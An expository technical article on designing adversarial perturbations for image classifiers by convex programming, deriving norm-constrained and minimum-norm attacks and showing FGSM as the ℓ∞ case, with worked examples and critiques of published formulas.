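# Designing adversarial perturbations by convex programming, and how this relates to fast gradient attacks

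## The attack problem and the tools needed to state it

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to the input of a trained machine-learning model that makes the model's output wrong. For example, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, added barely visible patterns to photographs that AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network, had labelled correctly. AlexNet then labelled every photograph in their printed sample an ostrich.

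Designing such a pattern is an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for either the most damaging change of a given size or the smallest change that does the intended damage. Both versions are hard to solve exactly for a neural network. They become easy if the attacker replaces the network with a linear approximation around the input, because they are then convex programming problems, in which every local optimum is also global. Fast gradient attacks, which compute a perturbation from one or a few gradients of the network, solve such simplified problems, some exactly and some approximately.

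### Classifiers and attackers

A classifier assigns an input x, a vector of numbers, to a class. For a greyscale image, the vector holds one number per pixel, usually between 0 (black) and 1 (white). The classifier computes a score fₗ(x) for each class l and outputs the class with the highest score. In a neural network, the scores may be class probabilities or logits, the raw numbers that a final softmax step turns into probabilities.

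The answer itself is awkward to optimise, since it stays constant over whole regions and then jumps. Balda, Behboodi and Mathar (2018), in *On Generation of Adversarial Examples using Convex Programming*, therefore work with the scores. If k is the class that the classifier predicts for the clean input x, and η is the perturbation, the margin function is

L(x + η) = fₖ(x + η) − max fₗ(x + η), with the maximum over all classes l other than k.

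The label changes when the margin L falls below zero. If a network scores a picture 5.0 for "dog", 3.2 for "cat" and 1.1 for "ostrich", L is 5.0 − 3.2 = 1.8, so a perturbation must reduce L by more than 1.8 to change the label.

An attacker's method depends on what the attacker knows and wants, and NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute, sorts attacks partly by these criteria. A white-box attacker knows the architecture and all the weights, and can therefore compute the gradient of any score with respect to the input. A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and can at most send queries and observe the answers. Fast gradient attacks need gradients, so they are white-box attacks. In *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) argue that the white-box assumption is realistic because an attacker with only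 query access can train a substitute network, attack it, and use the result against the original.

An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack has to produce a specific label the attacker chose in advance. Carlini and Wagner point out that a targeted attack can be turned into an untargeted one by running it against every wrong class and keeping the result closest to the original image.

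### Measuring the size of a perturbation

"Small" needs a definition, and the literature mostly takes it from the ℓp norms. For p of at least 1, the ℓp norm of η is

‖η‖ₚ = (|η₁|ᵖ + |η₂|ᵖ + … + |ηₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

As p grows without limit, the ℓp norm tends to the largest absolute value of any entry, which is the ℓ∞ norm. The ℓ0 measure counts the nonzero entries. People call it a norm, but it isn't strictly one, because doubling a perturbation leaves the count unchanged instead of doubling it. The last two columns of the table give each measure for a greyscale image of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels.

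| Measure | What it limits on an image | Every pixel changes by 0.1 | One pixel goes from black to white |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | The largest change to any pixel | 0.1 | 1 |
| ℓ2 | Total energy (the root of the summed squares) | 2.8 | 1 |
| ℓ1 | Total change (the sum of absolute changes) | 78.4 | 1 |
| ℓ0 | The number of altered pixels | 784 | 1 |

Under an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, the attacker may shift the whole image slightly but may not turn even one white pixel black. An ℓ0 budget of 1 lets the attacker blacken one white pixel but not change any others. The choice of norm also affects which perturbation an optimiser returns. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) describes ℓ∞ solutions as small changes to all features, ℓ1 solutions as sparse, sometimes changing only one feature, and ℓ2 solutions as spread out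 but still localised.

None of these measures matches human vision. In support of ℓ∞, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that because an 8-bit image discards everything below 1/255 of the brightness range, a sensible classifier should ignore any perturbation whose entries are all smaller than that. ℓ0 has some experimental support. *Global Robustness Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (2018) reports a study in which nearly all of the 349 participants still recognised images with fewer than 5.61% of the pixels altered, or about 44 pixels in the 784-pixel format above. The norms also treat pixels as continuous, whereas image files store whole numbers, so *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) argues for measuring distance between the integer images instead.

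### Convex sets, functions and programmes

A set is convex if the straight segment between any two of its points lies entirely inside it. A disc is convex and a ring is not. A function g is convex if, for any two points a and b and any t between 0 and 1,

g((1 − t)a + tb) ≤ (1 − t)g(a) + t·g(b).

A function is convex if the chord between any two points of its graph never dips below the graph. Linear functions are convex because their chords lie on the graph, and every norm is convex by the triangle inequality. A convex programme is the task of minimising a convex function over a convex set.

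Convexity is useful because every local minimum of a convex programme is also a global minimum, so a method that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck at a worse local minimum. To see why, suppose a is a local minimum, meaning that no permitted point close to a does better, and suppose some distant permitted point b has g(b) < g(a). Because the set is convex, the whole segment from a to b is permitted. Because g is convex, its value a fraction t of the way from a to b is at most (1 − t)g(a) + t·g(b), which is below g(a) for every t above zero. There are therefore better permitted points arbitrarily close to a, which contradicts the assumption that a is a local minimum.

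Norm budgets fit this framework because the perturbations with ‖η‖ₚ ≤ ε form a convex set for every p ≥ 1. The set is a cube for ℓ∞, a ball for ℓ2 and a diamond for ℓ1. An ℓ0 budget, which limits how many coordinates change, does not give a convex set. For example, a budget of one coordinate allows (1, 0) and (0, 1) but not their midpoint (½, ½), which changes two. Attackers who want to alter few pixels while keeping the problem convex usually use an ℓ1 budget instead.

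### Why the attack on a neural network is not convex

Hein and Andriushchenko write the untargeted attack as follows, with C standing for the set of valid inputs, such as images with all pixels between 0 and 1:

minimise ‖η‖ₚ subject to L(x + η) ≤ 0 and x + η in C.

The quantity to minimise and C are both convex, but the condition on L can make the problem non-convex, even for a linear classifier. The inputs that such a classifier assigns to class k form a region with flat walls, and the inputs outside that region do not form a convex set. They are a union of half-spaces, one for each rival class. Because each half-space is convex, the attacker can still find the minimum by solving one convex programme per rival class and keeping the smallest answer.

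With a neural network the individual pieces lose their convexity too. Most image networks use ReLU units, which pass a positive number on unchanged and replace a negative one by zero. Take an input with a single coordinate and a margin that depends on two such units:

L(x + η) = 1 − max(0, η − 1) − max(0, −η − 2).

The margin is zero or less when η ≥ 2 or η ≤ −3, so the perturbations that fool the classifier form two separate intervals. An attacker who searches to the left reaches −3 and stops there, because no smaller perturbation nearby fools the classifier, and misses the smallest one that does, η = 2. In a network with thousands of units and inputs with thousands of coordinates, the set of fooling perturbations can break up in far more complicated ways.

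The problem remains non-convex if the attacker fixes the budget and minimises L over all η with ‖η‖ₚ ≤ ε, because the permitted set is convex but L is not. Hein and Andriushchenko call the exact problem typically "non-convex and thus intractable". The "thus" is slightly too strong, since some non-convex problems are easy to solve, but the guarantee from the previous section no longer applies.

### The first attack: box-constrained L-BFGS

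Szegedy and colleagues, who coined the term "adversarial examples", met this difficulty at the outset. They wanted the perturbation r of smallest ℓ2 norm that gives the image a chosen label l while every pixel stays between 0 and 1. Unable to compute it exactly, they moved the label condition into the objective and minimised

c·|r| + loss(x + r, l), with x + r between 0 and 1 in every pixel.

The loss is low when the network assigns label l, and the constant c sets how heavily large perturbations are penalised. They minimised the sum with L-BFGS, a standard algorithm that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients, and repeated this for different values of c. They say they look for the smallest c that works, but since c multiplies the size term, the smallest perturbation should go with the largest c that still changes the label. They note that the method would be exact for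 a convex loss but is an approximation for neural networks.

The attack worked on every sample tested. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, perturbations with a root-mean-square size of about 0.06 per pixel reduced a small network's accuracy to 0%. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the digits hardly readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly, so the direction of a perturbation evidently matters much more than its size.

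### The fast gradient sign method and the linearity hypothesis

L-BFGS needs many gradient computations per image. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced it with a formula that needs one:

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y)).

Here J is the training loss, θ the network's weights, y the correct label, and ∇ₓ the gradient with respect to the input. The sign function keeps only the direction of each entry, so every pixel with a non-zero gradient moves by exactly ε, whichever way raises the loss. This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). A targeted attack replaces y with the target label and subtracts the step instead of adding it. FGSM uses the whole ℓ∞ budget in one step, without searching for the smallest perturbation. Carlini and Wagner stress that its designers meant it to be fast rather than optimal.

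The formula came from a theory by Goodfellow and colleagues, who attributed adversarial examples to the linear behaviour of deep networks. Earlier explanations had blamed the networks' extreme non-linearity. Their argument starts with one linear unit with weight vector w. A perturbation η changes the unit's output from w·x to w·x + w·η. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the most damaging perturbation is η = ε·sign(w), which shifts the output by ε·m·n, where n is the number of input coordinates and m is the average magnitude of a weight. The shift grows with n even though the limit on each coordinate stays fixed. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 coordinates, so with weights of magnitude 0.01 and ε = 0.007, the output shifts by about 10.5. If the signs were random, the typical shift would be about 0.03, which also explains why noise has a weak effect.

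The linearity hypothesis extends the argument from one unit to a whole network. It holds that networks behave so nearly linearly around their inputs that perturbations designed for a linear model also damage them. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that ReLUs and several other popular units are deliberately close to linear because that makes training easier. In their experiments, FGSM with ε = 0.25 raised the error rate of logistic regression, a linear model for which FGSM is exact, from 1.6% to 99% on distinguishing 3s from 7s. At the same ε, a non-linear network misclassified 89.4% of the perturbed MNIST digits.

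FGSM's success is weaker evidence for the linearity hypothesis than it seems, because the attack needs only the signs of the gradient to remain a fair guide over the length of the step. According to *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* (Jetley, Lord and Torr, 2018), Tanay and Griffin disputed the hypothesis early on with toy problems, and attributed the vulnerability to overfitting and to the angle at which the class boundary meets the data. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tests the hypothesis more directly. A ReLU network is exactly linear within regions of the input space, and the paper takes the hypothesis to predict that an image and its FGSM version lie in the same region. They did not, and the network was markedly more non-linear along the FGSM direction than along a random one. This counts against strict linearity, but less against a looser version,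 since a function can fall steadily across many linear regions. Linearising a network is a useful method of attack whether or not linearity causes the weakness.

### Towards a single convex formulation

Later attacks kept the linear approximation but used it differently. In *DeepFool*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) returned to searching for the smallest perturbation. They linearised the classifier again after each step and compared this procedure to sequential convex programming.

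Hein and Andriushchenko were working on defence. They wanted to prove that no perturbation below a certain size could change a given label, and they needed good attacks to see how tight their bounds were. They linearised the class scores, kept the limits on pixel values as constraints, and observed that the result was a convex programme.

A year later Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, at RWTH Aachen University, built two papers on that observation. They used first-order perturbation analysis, which signal-processing engineers use to estimate how an input error affects a system's output. The first paper formulates the attack as finding a perturbation that stays within a norm budget and brings the linearised margin below zero, a problem it credits to Hein and Andriushchenko. Such a perturbation may not exist, so the paper keeps one of the two conditions and optimises the other. Keeping the norm budget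 and replacing the margin with the training loss gives FGSM. Keeping the condition on the margin gives a single step of DeepFool. The second paper, *Perturbation Analysis of Learning Algorithms* (Balda, Behboodi and Mathar, 2018), appeared that December and extends the framework with new attacks on classifiers and a fuller treatment of regression, where the model outputs a number or an image and there is no label to change.

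## From the non-convex attack problem to a convex programme

Balda, Behboodi and Mathar start from the problem an attacker would ideally solve. They replace human judgement with a limit on the size of the perturbation, and they replace the margin with a linear function. The resulting problem is convex, but each substitution introduces its own error.

### The ideal problem and its oracle

If an attacker changes a picture of a dog so much that everyone sees a cat, the label "cat" is correct and the attack has failed. Wang, Gao and Qi (2016), in *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the usual definitions of an adversarial example did not exclude this case, because they required only that the classifier's answer change and that the input stay close to the original. They added an oracle, a decision process that supplies the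 true label, and required its answer to stay the same. For photographs, the oracle is usually a group of human annotators. For PDF malware, it can be a virtual machine that opens the file to check whether it is malicious.

Balda and colleagues treat the oracle as a second classifier with its own scores gₗ. With k again standing for the class that the attacked classifier predicts, the attacker needs a perturbation η that satisfies

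L(x + η) < 0 and gₖ(x + η) − max gₗ(x + η) > 0, where the maximum again leaves out k.

Both conditions refer to the same class k, so the formulation presupposes that the classifier and the oracle agree on the clean input.

Nobody can solve this problem directly, because the attacker has no formula for the oracle's scores and L is not convex. Balda and colleagues replace the oracle condition with a norm budget, ‖η‖ₚ ≤ ε, because an observer will not notice a small enough perturbation. Wang and colleagues state the assumption behind such a step, that the oracle almost always gives nearby inputs the same label. However, they measure closeness in the features the oracle uses, which can differ greatly from pixel distance. A person reading a handwritten 0 ignores the background, so an attacker could alter many background pixels without changing the person's answer, even though a pixel norm includes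 them all.

A norm budget can also be large enough to allow perturbations that change the true label. *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) calls these perturbations oracle-sensitive, and those that preserve the true label oracle-invariant. In the paper's simplified setting, perturbations against an ordinary classifier are oracle-invariant, while those against a robust classifier are oracle-sensitive because they alter features that correlate strongly with the true label. Hein and Andriushchenko describe a similar effect in classifiers they trained for robustness, where the change needed to fool the classifier was so large that the correct label changed too. The norm budget is therefore a reasonable substitute for the oracle when the classifier fails at small budgets, but doubtful when it does not.

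### Linearising the margin

The second substitution replaces the margin with its first-order approximation around the clean input:

L(x + η) ≈ L(x) + ∇L(x)·η.

The dot is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For a smooth network, the error shrinks with the square of the perturbation's size, so halving a small perturbation cuts the error to about a quarter. Below, L and ∇L without an argument are evaluated at the clean input.

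The gradient of the margin is ∇fₖ − ∇fᵣ, where r is the class other than k with the highest score on the clean input. The remaining classes do not affect the approximation.

In their first paper, Balda and colleagues derive these gradients layer by layer. Layer i multiplies its input by a weight matrix Wᵢ, adds a bias vector and applies an activation function, such as ReLU, to each entry. If the layer's input changes by a small vector Δ, its output changes by approximately DᵢWᵢΔ, where Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix that holds the slope of the activation function at each unit. This change is the Δ of the next layer, so the effects multiply. For a network with three layers, the matrix of derivatives of every output with respect to every input coordinate, known as the Jacobian, is

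J = D₃W₃ · D₂W₂ · D₁W₁.

Row l of J is the gradient of score l, and ∇L is row k minus row r. Attackers can compute ∇L without building J by using backpropagation, which also computes gradients for training, to pass a single vector backwards through the layers.

In a ReLU network, the diagonal entries of the D matrices are 1 for units that are on and 0 for units that are off. If the scores are logits, the linear approximation is exact as long as the perturbation switches no unit and the runner-up class stays the same. The slope of a ReLU is undefined at the point where it switches, so Balda and colleagues use a sub-derivative there, which can be any value from 0 to 1. Their formula also assumes that each activation function acts on one entry at a time. Each softmax probability depends on all the logits, so an attacker who works with probabilities has to replace the last diagonal matrix with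 the full matrix of softmax derivatives.

As an example, take an input with three coordinates and a hidden layer of three ReLU units whose weight rows are (1, 0, 1), (0, 1, 0) and (3, 1, −2). Let the margin be twice the output of the first unit, minus the output of the second, plus five times the output of the third, plus a constant. Suppose that at the clean input the first two units are on and the third is off. The gradient is then

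∇L = 2·(1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 0) + 5·0·(3, 1, −2) = (2, −1, 2).

Suppose also that L = 1. This value and ∇L = (2, −1, 2) are the running example.

The linear approximation does not capture the effect of steps in some directions. In the example, a small step along (1, 2, 0) changes the linearised margin by 2 − 2 = 0, so any effect it has on a smooth network must come from curvature. Balda and colleagues note that an attacker interested in such perturbations would need a quadratic or higher-order approximation.

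### When the budget is too small

After both substitutions, the attacker has to find a perturbation η such that

L + ∇L·η < 0 and ‖η‖ₚ ≤ ε.

The perturbations that meet the first condition form a half-space, and those that meet the second form a ball in the chosen norm. Both sets are convex, so the problem is too. However, they may not overlap. Balda and colleagues prove that no solution exists if

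ε‖∇L‖q < L, where 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The ℓq norm appears because it is the dual of the ℓp norm, meaning that ‖v‖q is the largest inner product of v with any vector of ℓp norm at most one. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are dual to each other, and the ℓ2 norm is its own dual.

The proof takes a few lines. Let η be any perturbation within the budget. Then −η/ε has ℓp norm at most one, so its inner product with ∇L is at most ‖∇L‖q. Multiplying by ε gives −∇L·η ≤ ε‖∇L‖q, and therefore

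L + ∇L·η ≥ L − ε‖∇L‖q.

If ε‖∇L‖q is smaller than L, the right-hand side is positive, and no perturbation within the budget can bring the linearised margin below zero.

The converse also holds. Some vector of norm one attains the largest inner product, so the attacker can reduce the linearised margin to L − ε‖∇L‖q. A solution therefore exists whenever ε exceeds L/‖∇L‖q. When ε equals this threshold, the linearised margin can reach zero but cannot become negative. The thresholds for the running example are as follows.

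| Norm of the budget | Dual norm of (2, −1, 2) | Threshold L/‖∇L‖q |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 2 + 1 + 2 = 5 | 1/5 |
| ℓ2 | √(4 + 1 + 4) = 3 | 1/3 |
| ℓ1 | 2 | 1/2 |

The three thresholds are in different norms, so the ℓ∞ threshold of 1/5 does not mean that the ℓ∞ attack changes the input least. Moving all three coordinates by 1/5 gives a perturbation of ℓ1 size 3/5, which is more than the 1/2 that an ℓ1 attacker needs.

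The calculation is exact for a linear model. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) proves this for two-class models that compute w·x and then apply any non-decreasing function. The worst perturbation within the budget shifts w·x against the correct label by ε times the dual norm of w.

### Two programmes from one problem

To avoid a problem that may have no solution, Balda and colleagues split it into two convex programmes:

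- Norm-constrained: minimise L + ∇L·η subject to ‖η‖ₚ ≤ ε.
- Minimum-norm: minimise ‖η‖ₚ subject to L + ∇L·η ≤ 0.

The norm-constrained programme always has a solution, and the attacker knows in advance how large the perturbation can be, but the label is not guaranteed to change. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 in the running example, the lowest possible linearised margin is 1 − 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is still positive, so the linearised classifier's label does not change.

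The minimum-norm programme has a solution whenever the gradient is not zero. That solution reduces the linearised margin to zero, which is a tie between the two classes, so the attacker has to enlarge the perturbation slightly to change the label. The attacker also cannot cap the perturbation's size in this programme, so it may be large enough for people to notice.

Both kinds of programme are older than the work on neural networks. Wang and colleagues trace them to computer security, where Lowd and Meek (2005) looked for the smallest change that makes a detector classify a malicious input as benign, and Biggio and colleagues (2013) minimised the detector's score within a maximum distance. Both formulations use the classifier's actual score, whereas *Learning with a Strong Adversary* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2015) states the minimum-norm programme for a network with linearised softmax outputs.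 Balda and colleagues' contribution is to derive both programmes from a single problem.

Balda and colleagues call their norm-constrained programme "fundamentally different" from DeepFool and from Hein and Andriushchenko's attack, where the norm is the objective. With no other constraints, the difference is slight. As they observe, the solutions of the two programmes point in the same direction and differ only in length, and the solutions coincide when ε = L/‖∇L‖q. The choice matters more when the attacker adds constraints such as limits on pixel values, because increasing the budget can then change the direction of the best perturbation as well as its length.

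Balda and colleagues also say that the minimum-norm solution can fool the classifier. This is certain only for the linearised classifier, since the real margin may still be positive at the same point. Hein and Andriushchenko acknowledge the same problem with their own attack. They make the gap between the two scores in the linear constraint adjustable, and use a binary search to find the value at which the perturbation just reaches the network's real decision boundary.

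### Several rival classes

The linearised margin contains only the runner-up in score, which is not always the easiest class to reach. An attacker can instead linearise the gap to each rival separately. For rival l, let cₗ = fₖ − fₗ be the gap on the clean input and vₗ = ∇fₖ − ∇fₗ its gradient. Under this approximation, rival l overtakes the predicted class k when the perturbation η lies in the half-space cₗ + vₗ·η < 0.

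A linear classifier predicts the same class throughout a polyhedron with at most one face per rival class, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the smallest untargeted attack as a step to the nearest face. The region outside the polyhedron is the non-convex union of half-spaces from the previous section, so finding the smallest attack exactly takes one convex programme per rival. By the argument from the infeasibility proof, the distance to rival l's half-space is cₗ/‖vₗ‖q, and the attacker chooses the rival with the smallest distance.

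In the earlier example, the picture scores 5.0 for "dog", 3.2 for "cat" and 1.1 for "ostrich", so the gaps are 1.8 for "cat" and 3.9 for "ostrich". If the classifier is linear and the gradients of these gaps have dual norms of 6 and 39, "cat" is 1.8/6 = 0.3 away and "ostrich" is 3.9/39 = 0.1 away. At a budget of 0.2, the infeasibility condition holds for the linearised margin, because 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 is less than 1.8, but a perturbation of that size can still change the label to "ostrich". The theorem is correct about the linearised margin, but even for a linear classifier it doesn't rule out success against a class other than the runner-up.

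With a fixed budget, the attacker should pick the rival with the lowest cₗ − ε‖vₗ‖q, and the best choice can depend on ε. In the example, it is "cat" for budgets below about 0.064 and "ostrich" above that. Checking every rival requires one gradient per class. According to Huang and colleagues, this takes K times as much computation as a single loss gradient for K classes, which is a strong reason to use only the runner-up when a network has a thousand classes.

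In a targeted attack, by contrast, the target class t must score higher than every other class, so the successful perturbations lie in an intersection of half-spaces. That intersection is convex, so a single convex programme finds the smallest targeted perturbation of the linearised classifier. The solution has no general formula, because the nearest point may lie on an edge or corner where t ties with several classes, and a solver has to find which ones. The programme is linear for ℓ1 and ℓ∞ and quadratic for ℓ2.

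A common shortcut keeps only the half-space where the target outscores the originally predicted class. Balda and colleagues define a targeted margin as fₖ − fₜ, which is negative in this half-space. Huang and colleagues point out that such a condition is necessary but not sufficient, since a third class may score higher still. Suppose the input has one coordinate, η is the perturbation, and the scores are 1 + η for the predicted class, −η for another class and −1 for the target. The target's score equals the predicted class's at η = −2, but there the other class scores highest, at 2. The target outscores the predicted class only for η below −2 and outscores the other class only for η above 1. These two half-spaces do not overlap, so a targeted attack is impossible.

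### A measure of robustness, and a guarantee

The threshold L/‖∇L‖q is the distance from an input to the linearised decision boundary. Balda and colleagues propose averaging it over a test set to measure a classifier's robustness, with a lower average meaning that the classifier is easier to fool. They offer this alongside a measure by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who divide the size of the smallest perturbation found for each image by the size of the image and average the results. That measure requires an attack on every image, while the threshold requires only the margin and one gradient per image.

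The ratio guarantees nothing for a non-linear network, because the gradient describes the margin at a single point. The one-coordinate margin from the previous section shows how badly it can fail:

L(x + η) = 1 − max(0, η − 1) − max(0, −η − 2).

At η = 0 both ReLU units are off, so the gradient is zero and the ratio is infinite, even though any η above 2 fools the classifier. The ratio can also be too low when the margin falls steeply at first and then levels off.

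The ratio also depends on which scores are used in the margin. Suppose a linear two-class classifier has a logit gap of 10, and the gradient of that gap has a dual norm of 50. The ratio is 10/50 = 0.2, which is the exact distance to the boundary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities of about 0.99995 and 0.00005. The difference between these probabilities barely changes when the input changes slightly, so its gradient is tiny and the ratio rises to about 220, even though the decision boundary is the same. Balda and colleagues define the scores as probabilities, so a classifier can have a high ratio merely because its probabilities are extreme.

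Hein and Andriushchenko had already proved a bound that avoids these failures. For each rival l and radius R, let Mₗ(R) be the largest value of ‖∇fₖ(y) − ∇fₗ(y)‖q over all points y within distance R of x. Their theorem states that the label cannot change as long as ‖η‖ₚ is smaller than both R and

(fₖ(x) − fₗ(x)) / Mₗ(R) for every rival l.

The proof follows the straight line from x to x + η. The change in the gap between the two scores is the integral of the gap's slope along this line. While the line stays within distance R of x, the dual-norm inequality limits the size of the slope to at most Mₗ(R)·‖η‖ₚ. To close a gap of cₗ, such a perturbation must therefore have a norm of at least cₗ/Mₗ(R). The limit R is needed because the gradients may be larger further out, and one can choose the R that gives the strongest guarantee.

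The bound has the same form as the ratio, but it uses the largest gradient in a neighbourhood of x instead of the gradient at x. In the one-coordinate example, the slope is zero up to a distance of 1 and reaches size 1 just beyond it, so the best guarantee is 1, which is below the true distance of 2. Hein and Andriushchenko assume smooth scores, but the argument also works for ReLU units. For a classifier with linear scores, the gradients are the same everywhere, so the bound is exact.

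Finding the largest gradient is also a non-convex problem. Hein and Andriushchenko derive upper bounds on it for kernel methods and for networks with one hidden layer, and warn that the computation grows rapidly with depth because almost every path through the network needs separate treatment. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, bounding the gradient only in a neighbourhood of x gave guarantees up to eight times as large as bounding it over the whole input space.

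For larger networks, *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2018) introduced CLEVER, a score computed from gradient norms at random points around x. It uses extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, to estimate the largest norm in that region. As *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) explains, the estimate is the upper end-point of a reverse Weibull distribution. *On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) adapts the score to networks that mask their gradients by transforming their inputs in non-differentiable ways, a defence that would make the plain ratio meaningless. CLEVER uses more than the single gradient in Balda and colleagues' ratio, but it is still an estimate, and it overstates the safe distance if the samples miss a steep region.

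## Solutions under each norm, and the fast gradient sign method

The infeasibility proof uses a limit on how much a perturbation within the budget can lower the linearised margin. The perturbation that reaches this limit solves the norm-constrained programme, and one formula gives that perturbation for almost every norm.

### Hölder's inequality and its equality case

The limit comes from Hölder's inequality, which holds for any two vectors when 1/p + 1/q = 1:

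|∇L·η| ≤ ‖∇L‖q · ‖η‖ₚ.

To prove it for p strictly between 1 and ∞, scale both vectors so that their norms are one, and write dᵢ for the entries of ∇L. Young's inequality, an elementary fact about pairs of non-negative numbers, gives

|dᵢηᵢ| ≤ |dᵢ|^q/q + |ηᵢ|^p/p, with equality only if |dᵢ|^q = |ηᵢ|^p.

The right-hand side sums to 1/q + 1/p = 1 over all coordinates, which is the product of the two norms. Hölder's inequality is therefore an equality only if Young's inequality is an equality in every coordinate and all the products dᵢηᵢ have the same sign, so that none cancel.

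An attacker wants ∇L·η to be as negative as possible, so each ηᵢ must have the opposite sign to dᵢ and a magnitude proportional to |dᵢ|^(q/p). Since q/p = q − 1, scaling the result to norm ε gives

ηᵢ = −ε · sign(dᵢ) · |dᵢ|^(q−1) / (‖∇L‖q)^(q−1).

Balda and colleagues state this solution, which lowers the linearised margin to L − ε‖∇L‖q, in both of their papers. Ribeiro and Schön (2022) write in *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* that most adversarial attacks are based on this equality case.

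The exponent q − 1 equals 1/(p − 1) and controls how strongly the attack concentrates on the most sensitive coordinates. In the running example, ∇L = (2, −1, 2), so the first entry of the gradient is twice as large in magnitude as the second. The first coordinate therefore moves twice as far as the second for p = 2, about 1.4 times as far for p = 3, and 1,024 times as far for p = 1.1, where the exponent is 10.

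### The three common norms

For ℓ∞, q is 1 and the exponent is zero, so the size of each gradient entry no longer matters:

η = −ε · sign(∇L).

The ℓ∞ budget limits each coordinate separately, so the attacker can move each by the full ε in whichever direction lowers the margin. The solution is a corner of the cube of permitted perturbations. If a gradient entry is zero, any change of up to ε in that coordinate is equally effective, and the usual convention sign(0) = 0 leaves the coordinate unchanged.

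For ℓ2, the exponent is 1 and the solution is a step of length ε against the gradient:

η = −ε · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₂.

For ℓ1, the general formula does not apply because q is infinite. Each unit of budget used on coordinate i lowers the linearised margin by |dᵢ|, so the attacker should use the whole budget on the coordinate with the largest |dᵢ|. If several coordinates tie for the largest entry, any division of the budget among them is optimal. In the example, coordinates 1 and 3 tie, so the attacker can lower either one by ε or lower both by ε/2. The general formula approaches the even split as p falls towards 1. Balda and colleagues remark that their formula already provides single-pixel attacks on greyscale images. This is true in the limit unless there is a tie, in which case the attacker has to choose one of the tied pixels.

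The choice can matter for the real network. The example has a hidden unit with weights (3, 1, −2) that is off at the clean input and would raise the margin if it came on. Lowering coordinate 1 moves this unit further from switching on, whereas lowering coordinate 3 by 0.5 raises its input by 1 and may switch it on. The two attacks are equal under the linear approximation because it leaves out units that are off.

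Ribeiro and Schön also split the budget evenly among tied entries, but their printed ℓ1 formula selects the largest entry instead of the entry with the largest absolute value. For the vector (−3, 1), the formula would change the second coordinate and give an inner product of 1, even though 3 is possible.

The table gives the solutions of both programmes for the running example.

| Norm | Norm-constrained solution | Linearised margin it reaches | Minimum-norm solution |
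|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | −ε·(1, −1, 1) | 1 − 5ε | −0.2·(1, −1, 1) |
| ℓ2 | −(ε/3)·(2, −1, 2) | 1 − 3ε | −(1/9)·(2, −1, 2) |
| ℓ1 | −ε on coordinate 1 or 3 | 1 − 2ε | −0.5 on coordinate 1 or 3 |

### The constant in the minimum-norm solution

The minimum-norm solution has the same direction and a norm of L/‖∇L‖q. Putting this value in place of ε gives

ηᵢ = −L · sign(dᵢ) · |dᵢ|^(q−1) / (‖∇L‖q)^q.

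We can check this by multiplying each ηᵢ by dᵢ and adding the results. The numerators sum to −L·(‖∇L‖q)^q, so ∇L·η = −L and the linearised margin is zero.

In the second paper by Balda and colleagues, this formula has the power q − 1 in the divisor instead of q, which makes the perturbation too large by a factor of ‖∇L‖q. In the ℓ2 version of the example, the printed formula gives −(1/3)·(2, −1, 2), which has length 1 instead of 1/3 and takes the linearised margin to −2 instead of zero. In the ℓ∞ version it gives −(1, −1, 1), which moves every coordinate by 1 when 0.2 is enough. On an image with pixel values from 0 to 1, a change of 1 would be the whole brightness range.

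The printed formula must be wrong, because it gives a perturbation of norm L whatever the gradient. Multiplying all of a classifier's scores by ten makes L ten times as large but doesn't move the decision boundary. The printed perturbation is too long when the gradient norm is above 1 and too short when it is below 1. If all scores in the example are divided by ten, L is 0.1 and the ℓ2 norm of the gradient is 0.3, so the formula gives a step of length 0.1, which leaves the linearised margin at 0.07.

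Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also derive DeepFool's formula from Hölder's inequality, and their version has the correct power q. They subtract the predicted class's score from the rival's, so their gradient in the example is (−2, 1, −2). The ℓ2 step is then (1/9)·(−2, 1, −2) and the ℓ∞ step is (1/5)·(−1, 1, −1), which both match the table. They multiply the final perturbation by 1.02 to get past the boundary, where the two scores tie. The misprint probably did not affect Balda and colleagues' experiments, because their own attacks use the norm-constrained formula.

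### FGSM as the ℓ∞ solution

The derivation never used the fact that L is a margin. It works for any differentiable objective, so an attacker can replace L by −J, the negative of the training loss. Minimising the linearised −J under an ℓ∞ budget gives

η = −ε · sign(−∇J) = ε · sign(∇J),

which is FGSM. Goodfellow and colleagues obtained it in the same way, by linearising the loss and looking for the best perturbation under a limit on the largest entry.

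Other norms give variants of FGSM. The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (Akhtar and Mian, 2018) describes two. Miyato and colleagues divide the loss gradient by its ℓ2 norm and multiply it by ε, which gives the ℓ2 solution. Kurakin and colleagues divide the gradient by its ℓ∞ norm instead. Their perturbation stays within an ℓ∞ budget but does not solve the ℓ∞ programme, because only coordinates where the gradient is largest in magnitude move by the full ε. Applied to the margin in the running example, it gives −ε·(1, −0.5, 1) and lowers the linearised margin by 4.5ε instead of 5ε.

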